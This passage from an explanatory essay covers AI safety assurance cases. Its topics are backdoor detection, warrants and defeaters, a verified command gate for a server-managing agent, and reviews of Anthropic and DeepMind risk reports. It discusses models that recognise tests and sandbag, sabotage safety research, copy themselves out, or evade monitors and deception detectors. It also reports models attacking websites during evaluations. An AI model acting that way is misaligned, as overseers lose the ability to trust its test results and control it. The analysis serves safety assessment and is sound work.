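Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuits in the proof. But trained networks are already hard to read, so ARC treats the result as a warning. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. A record of training might give a developer such a key, which is another reason for ARC's plan to keep that record.

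For simpler functions, examining the structure can reveal the backdoor. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches any particular endpoint more than 30 questions deep with probability below 1/2<sup>30</sup>, so its total chance of reaching an endpoint that deep is less than one in a million.

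Suppose an attacker's altered tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2<sup>60</sup>. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same two endpoints as the trigger, so the depths of these endpoints must add up to at least 60 questions. The trigger is random, so its endpoint in the original tree is almost certainly less than 30 questions deep, which means its endpoint in the altered tree must be more than 30 deep. The defender only has to count the questions on an input's path through the tree and raise an alarm if there are more than 30.

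This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no trusted examples. It works because the structure of a decision tree guarantees that a rare exception leaves a visible sign. Nobody has yet found a comparable sign for neural networks.

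## How assurance cases combine checking and explanation

An assurance case sets out how several pieces of evidence together support a safety claim. A developer who wants to release an AI system rarely has one proof or test that settles whether it is safe, but may have an exhaustive check of a small component, a large sample of conversations, a month of red-teaming and a partial explanation of the model.

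### Claims, evidence and warrants

An assurance case is a tree with the main safety claim at the top, supporting subclaims below it, and evidence, such as a test report or a proof, at the bottom. At each step, a warrant links the lower parts to the claim above them. The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (Hitchcock and Verheij, *Arguing on the Toulmin Model*, 2006).

In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call the warrant a side claim and require evidence for it, as they do for any other claim. Suppose engineers argue that a test was sound because the program that judged the results was correct, the procedure was correct and the testers ran the right software. The side claim is that nothing else could have made the test unsound.

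A warrant is also the step from tested situations to untested ones, for example from 10,000 clean trials to "never". When nobody writes it down, the argument still depends on that step, but reviewers can't examine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds this fault in a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The template attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

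### Defeaters and the weight of evidence

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a command that gets past a filter. An undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence does not establish the claim, for instance because the testers used last month's version of the filter.

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters and record them in the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) points out that people judging a safety argument are prone to confirmation bias. A developer who finds a defeater can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk.

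*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries this on a case about hackers who misuse AI. One claim in the case, that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, has a defeater. For the exercise, the paper assumes that monitoring might be late but would not miss an attack, and so treats the doubt as minor. Dismissing the doubt this way would be unreasonable if monitoring could miss an attack altogether.

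Evidence carries weight only if it would look different if the claim were false. *Assurance 2.0* includes a measure of this, where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The filter that must block 40 commands passes all 40 tests with probability 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is faulty, so the weight is 1, the highest possible value. If a safe model always passes a safety test and a dangerous model passes it 90% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, the weight is only 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these weights, because people would have to guess the probabilities. They mainly want assessors to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

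### A gate with 960 decisions

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers. It can issue 40 fixed commands, such as "restart the mail server" or "delete the oldest backup". It works at one of three permission levels, and the servers are in one of eight modes, such as normal operation or maintenance. A small program, the gate, allows or refuses each command based only on the command, the permission level and the mode, so there are 40 × 3 × 8 = 960 possible cases. Engineers can write down the right decision for each case, then check the gate against all of them in less than a second.

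This check can prove that the gate follows its specification. But the company wants to know that the agent will do no harm, and the step from one claim to the other needs three more premises:

- Every command passes through the gate.
- The gate in use is the one that the engineers checked.
- No sequence of allowed commands does harm.

Engineers can support the first two by inspecting the system. The third is false. Deleting the oldest backup is routine, so the gate allows it in maintenance mode. If the company keeps ten backups and the agent deletes the oldest one ten times, no backups are left, even though the gate made every decision correctly.

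Checking every sequence of commands, instead of every single command, soon becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. If the gate allows all 40 commands, there are roughly 10<sup>16</sup> sequences of ten. A simulator that tried a billion sequences a second would need four months to check them all, and about 3.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> years to check all sequences of 20.

An invariant avoids the search. The engineers choose the rule "at least one backup exists". The gate cannot enforce it yet, because it does not know how many backups there are, so they add an input that tells it whether there is more than one. This doubles the number of decisions to 1,920, which is still easy to check. They can then argue:

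1. At least one backup exists at the start.
2. The gate refuses to delete a backup when only one is left.
3. None of the other 39 commands removes a backup.
4. The gate waits for each command to finish before it considers the next.

Together, these points prove that a backup remains after any number of commands. The engineers establish point 2 by exhaustive checking and points 3 and 4 by reading the code. Point 4 is easy to forget, but without it the gate might approve two deletion commands before either took effect. If only two backups existed, both could be lost.

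A reviewer could still find defeaters, such as a wrong count of backups, a person deleting the last one by hand, or a last backup that can't be read. The proof also covers only one kind of harm. An agent could leave the backups intact and still do harm by restarting the mail server every minute. To show that no allowed sequence does harm, the engineers would need an argument for each kind of harm and a reason to believe that their list of harms is complete.

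### Making the claim smaller

The argument about the backups does not depend on the model, so it would hold even if the model were trying to destroy them. This is the main advantage of putting a simple, verified component around a complex one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how critical components work internally. Nobody understands large language models that well. Engineers can instead design the system so that its safety does not depend on the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object to the shift in attention from using AI safely to making AI itself safe.

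A restricted interface makes such designs easier. An agent with 40 fixed commands has far fewer ways to do harm than one that can type anything into a computer's command line. But each smaller claim leaves something out:

| Original claim | Smaller claim that engineers can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never destroys data | At least one backup always exists | Changes made since the last backup |
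| The agent never leaks data | The agent has no command that sends data outside the company | Secrets in a summary that an employee forwards |
| The agent never exceeds its authority | The agent cannot change its own permission level | An operator whom the agent persuades to raise it |

In the last two rows, the harm passes through a person, whose behaviour the engineers cannot enumerate either.

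Restricting the interface also makes the agent less useful. A single command that lets it send a message it wrote itself would add more possible inputs than anyone could check. A coding agent can't do its job without writing unrestricted text.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case. In it, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. No gate could contain a list of every acceptable change to the software. The draft case relies on code monitoring, IT security and robots that stay safe even if harmful code reaches them.

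It also limits the claim to one configuration for three months. If the company upgrades the model, the agent is no longer allowed to add code to the product until engineers have assessed the new version. The company therefore doesn't need to argue that future models will behave like the current one, but it has to repeat part of the work with every upgrade.

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters in their draft. One is that the agent might do harm faster than people can respond, however well they monitor it. Another is that the draft does not derive its target of one in 10,000 for the main claim. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case can support a decision to fund further work but not yet a decision to use the agent.

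### The premises in published cases

Published assurance arguments about the most advanced models usually make broader claims than the claim about the backups. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument, which they trace to 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Balesni and colleagues. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm, and an alignment argument is that the model would not try to cause it.

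Anthropic publishes risk reports on its Claude models. It called its 2025 pilot a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had achieved a preset level of risk. The table compares two later reports with a 2025 Google DeepMind case about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Developer and date | Claim | Main evidence | Premise that carries the claim past the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Tests and monitoring found no severe misalignment | Models cannot hide dangerous behaviour well |
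| Anthropic, February 2026 | The risk of sabotage is very low | Experience with earlier models and an assessment of this one's behaviour | The model cannot undermine the assessment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims | Poor results on tests of stealth and situational awareness | Severe harm requires both abilities, and a model that fails the tests lacks them in use |

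Misalignment here means a model's internal reasoning departs from what its developers and society would accept. The August report covers models that Anthropic uses heavily in its own work, including the unreleased Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, examines the claims in Anthropic's report one by one. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic found that they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would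 fail if this one were false.

Another premise is that eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, cover the risks well enough. Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out these eight rules out the rest. Anthropic chose its defences with the same eight pathways in mind, so success against them does not show how Anthropic would handle a pathway nobody had considered. The list works like a coverage criterion, and the premise that it covers enough of the risks needs its own evidence.

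Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In three incidents, models had attacked real websites during evaluations that mistakenly gave them internet access, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that no such incidents had occurred outside the 141,006 runs it had reviewed.

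The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's programs meant to block dangerous answers about biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing how accurately these programs recognise dangerous answers would not have revealed this gap. A control argument also needs evidence that everything passes through the control, as it must with the gate.

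Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, is unusually explicit about why its evidence should support its conclusions. It makes one claim about the results of the alignment assessment and another that the model cannot undermine that assessment. The second claim rests partly on the model's unreliability at complex tasks. This inability argument weakens as models improve, even if later models pass the same assessment.

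Inability evidence is already running out in another area, AI that automates research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from such AI was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support this claim. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show what they are unable to do.

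Even a correct result can seem to support a broader claim than it does. Three days after publishing a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

### An outside review of an inability argument

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument in detail. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, which made the review possible.

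DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to match their stealth. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

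Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeded it. Both incidents show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do great damage before anyone reacts. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a deliberate saboteur would escape detection, but a saboteur would need only one such change that looked like an honest mistake.

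The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which could add to its abilities.

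*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects more generally that many AI safety cases are based on a developer examining a finished model and finding nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers do test engines, but they base their confidence mainly on design decisions made throughout development to prevent failures. This gives them a structural explanation that developers of large neural networks mostly lack.

### Evidence that fails together

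Developers with no single strong argument often combine several weaker ones. How much this helps depends on whether the main claim needs all of them to be sound or only one.

If a claim needs 20 independent subclaims to be true and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 82%. At 95% each, it falls to 36%. A long argument of this kind can therefore be weak even though every step looks convincing.

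DeepMind's argument has the opposite form. Severe harm is assumed to require both stealth and situational awareness, so showing that the model lacks either one would be enough. If each conclusion had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But Barrett and colleagues list as a serious defeater that both conclusions rely on the same kind of test. A model that deliberately did badly could mislead testers about both abilities, and the chance that both conclusions were wrong could then be as high as 10%.

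The next table shows how a shared weakness affects a series of safety tests. It assumes that half of the models tested are dangerous, that safe models pass every test, and that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any particular test. In the middle column, the test results are independent. In the right-hand column, one in ten dangerous models detects every test and always passes, while the others pass each test 11% of the time, so each test on its own is as informative as in the middle column.

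| Different tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous if results are independent | Chance if some dangerous models recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

If the tests share a weakness, the chance never falls below 9.1%, no matter how many such tests the developer adds. The developer cannot see this limit from a single test, because the two columns start at the same value. To get below 9.1%, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on fooling the model.

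### Whether interpretability can supply it

Evidence from inside a model might meet that need, since a model's internal processes may be harder to fake than its answers. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such evidence.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks argues against relying on mechanistic interpretability. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model would probably do the same job, so a short explanation must leave out unusual cases.

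Hendrycks also points to past problems in interpretability research. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared with a different set of sentences. Researchers spent months finding the units responsible for one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

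Hendrycks prefers to study patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule. Such patterns may be more useful for monitoring or adjusting a model. But a pattern found on a sample of inputs might not hold on other inputs, so relying on it needs the same justification as relying on a behavioural test.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that interpretability will reliably detect deception, despite once believing it would. In a 2025 essay, Nanda argues that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, even though interpretability tools also make errors. Unless there is a major breakthrough, perhaps one made with AI's help, Nanda expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI systems far more intelligent than people. Interpretability can still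 add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods.

As the last table shows, an interpretability method would lower the limit from 9.1% to 4.8% if it caught half of the dangerous models that recognise every test. No number of additional behavioural tests could do this.

ARC's mechanistic estimates are more ambitious. Hendrycks's argument about length applies less to them, because ARC's explanations can be about as long as the weights and only a program has to read them. They could therefore include the unusual cases. But ARC has not yet managed this even for its 432-weight network, so no developer can yet base a safety case for a language model on these estimates.

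Nanda's more modest use is available now, but its value depends on the method failing on different models than the tests do. Researchers often calibrate deception detectors on situations they have staged. If a model recognises staged situations and is honest in them, the calibration data might contain no examples of its real deception, and the detector could then miss the same deception that the tests miss.
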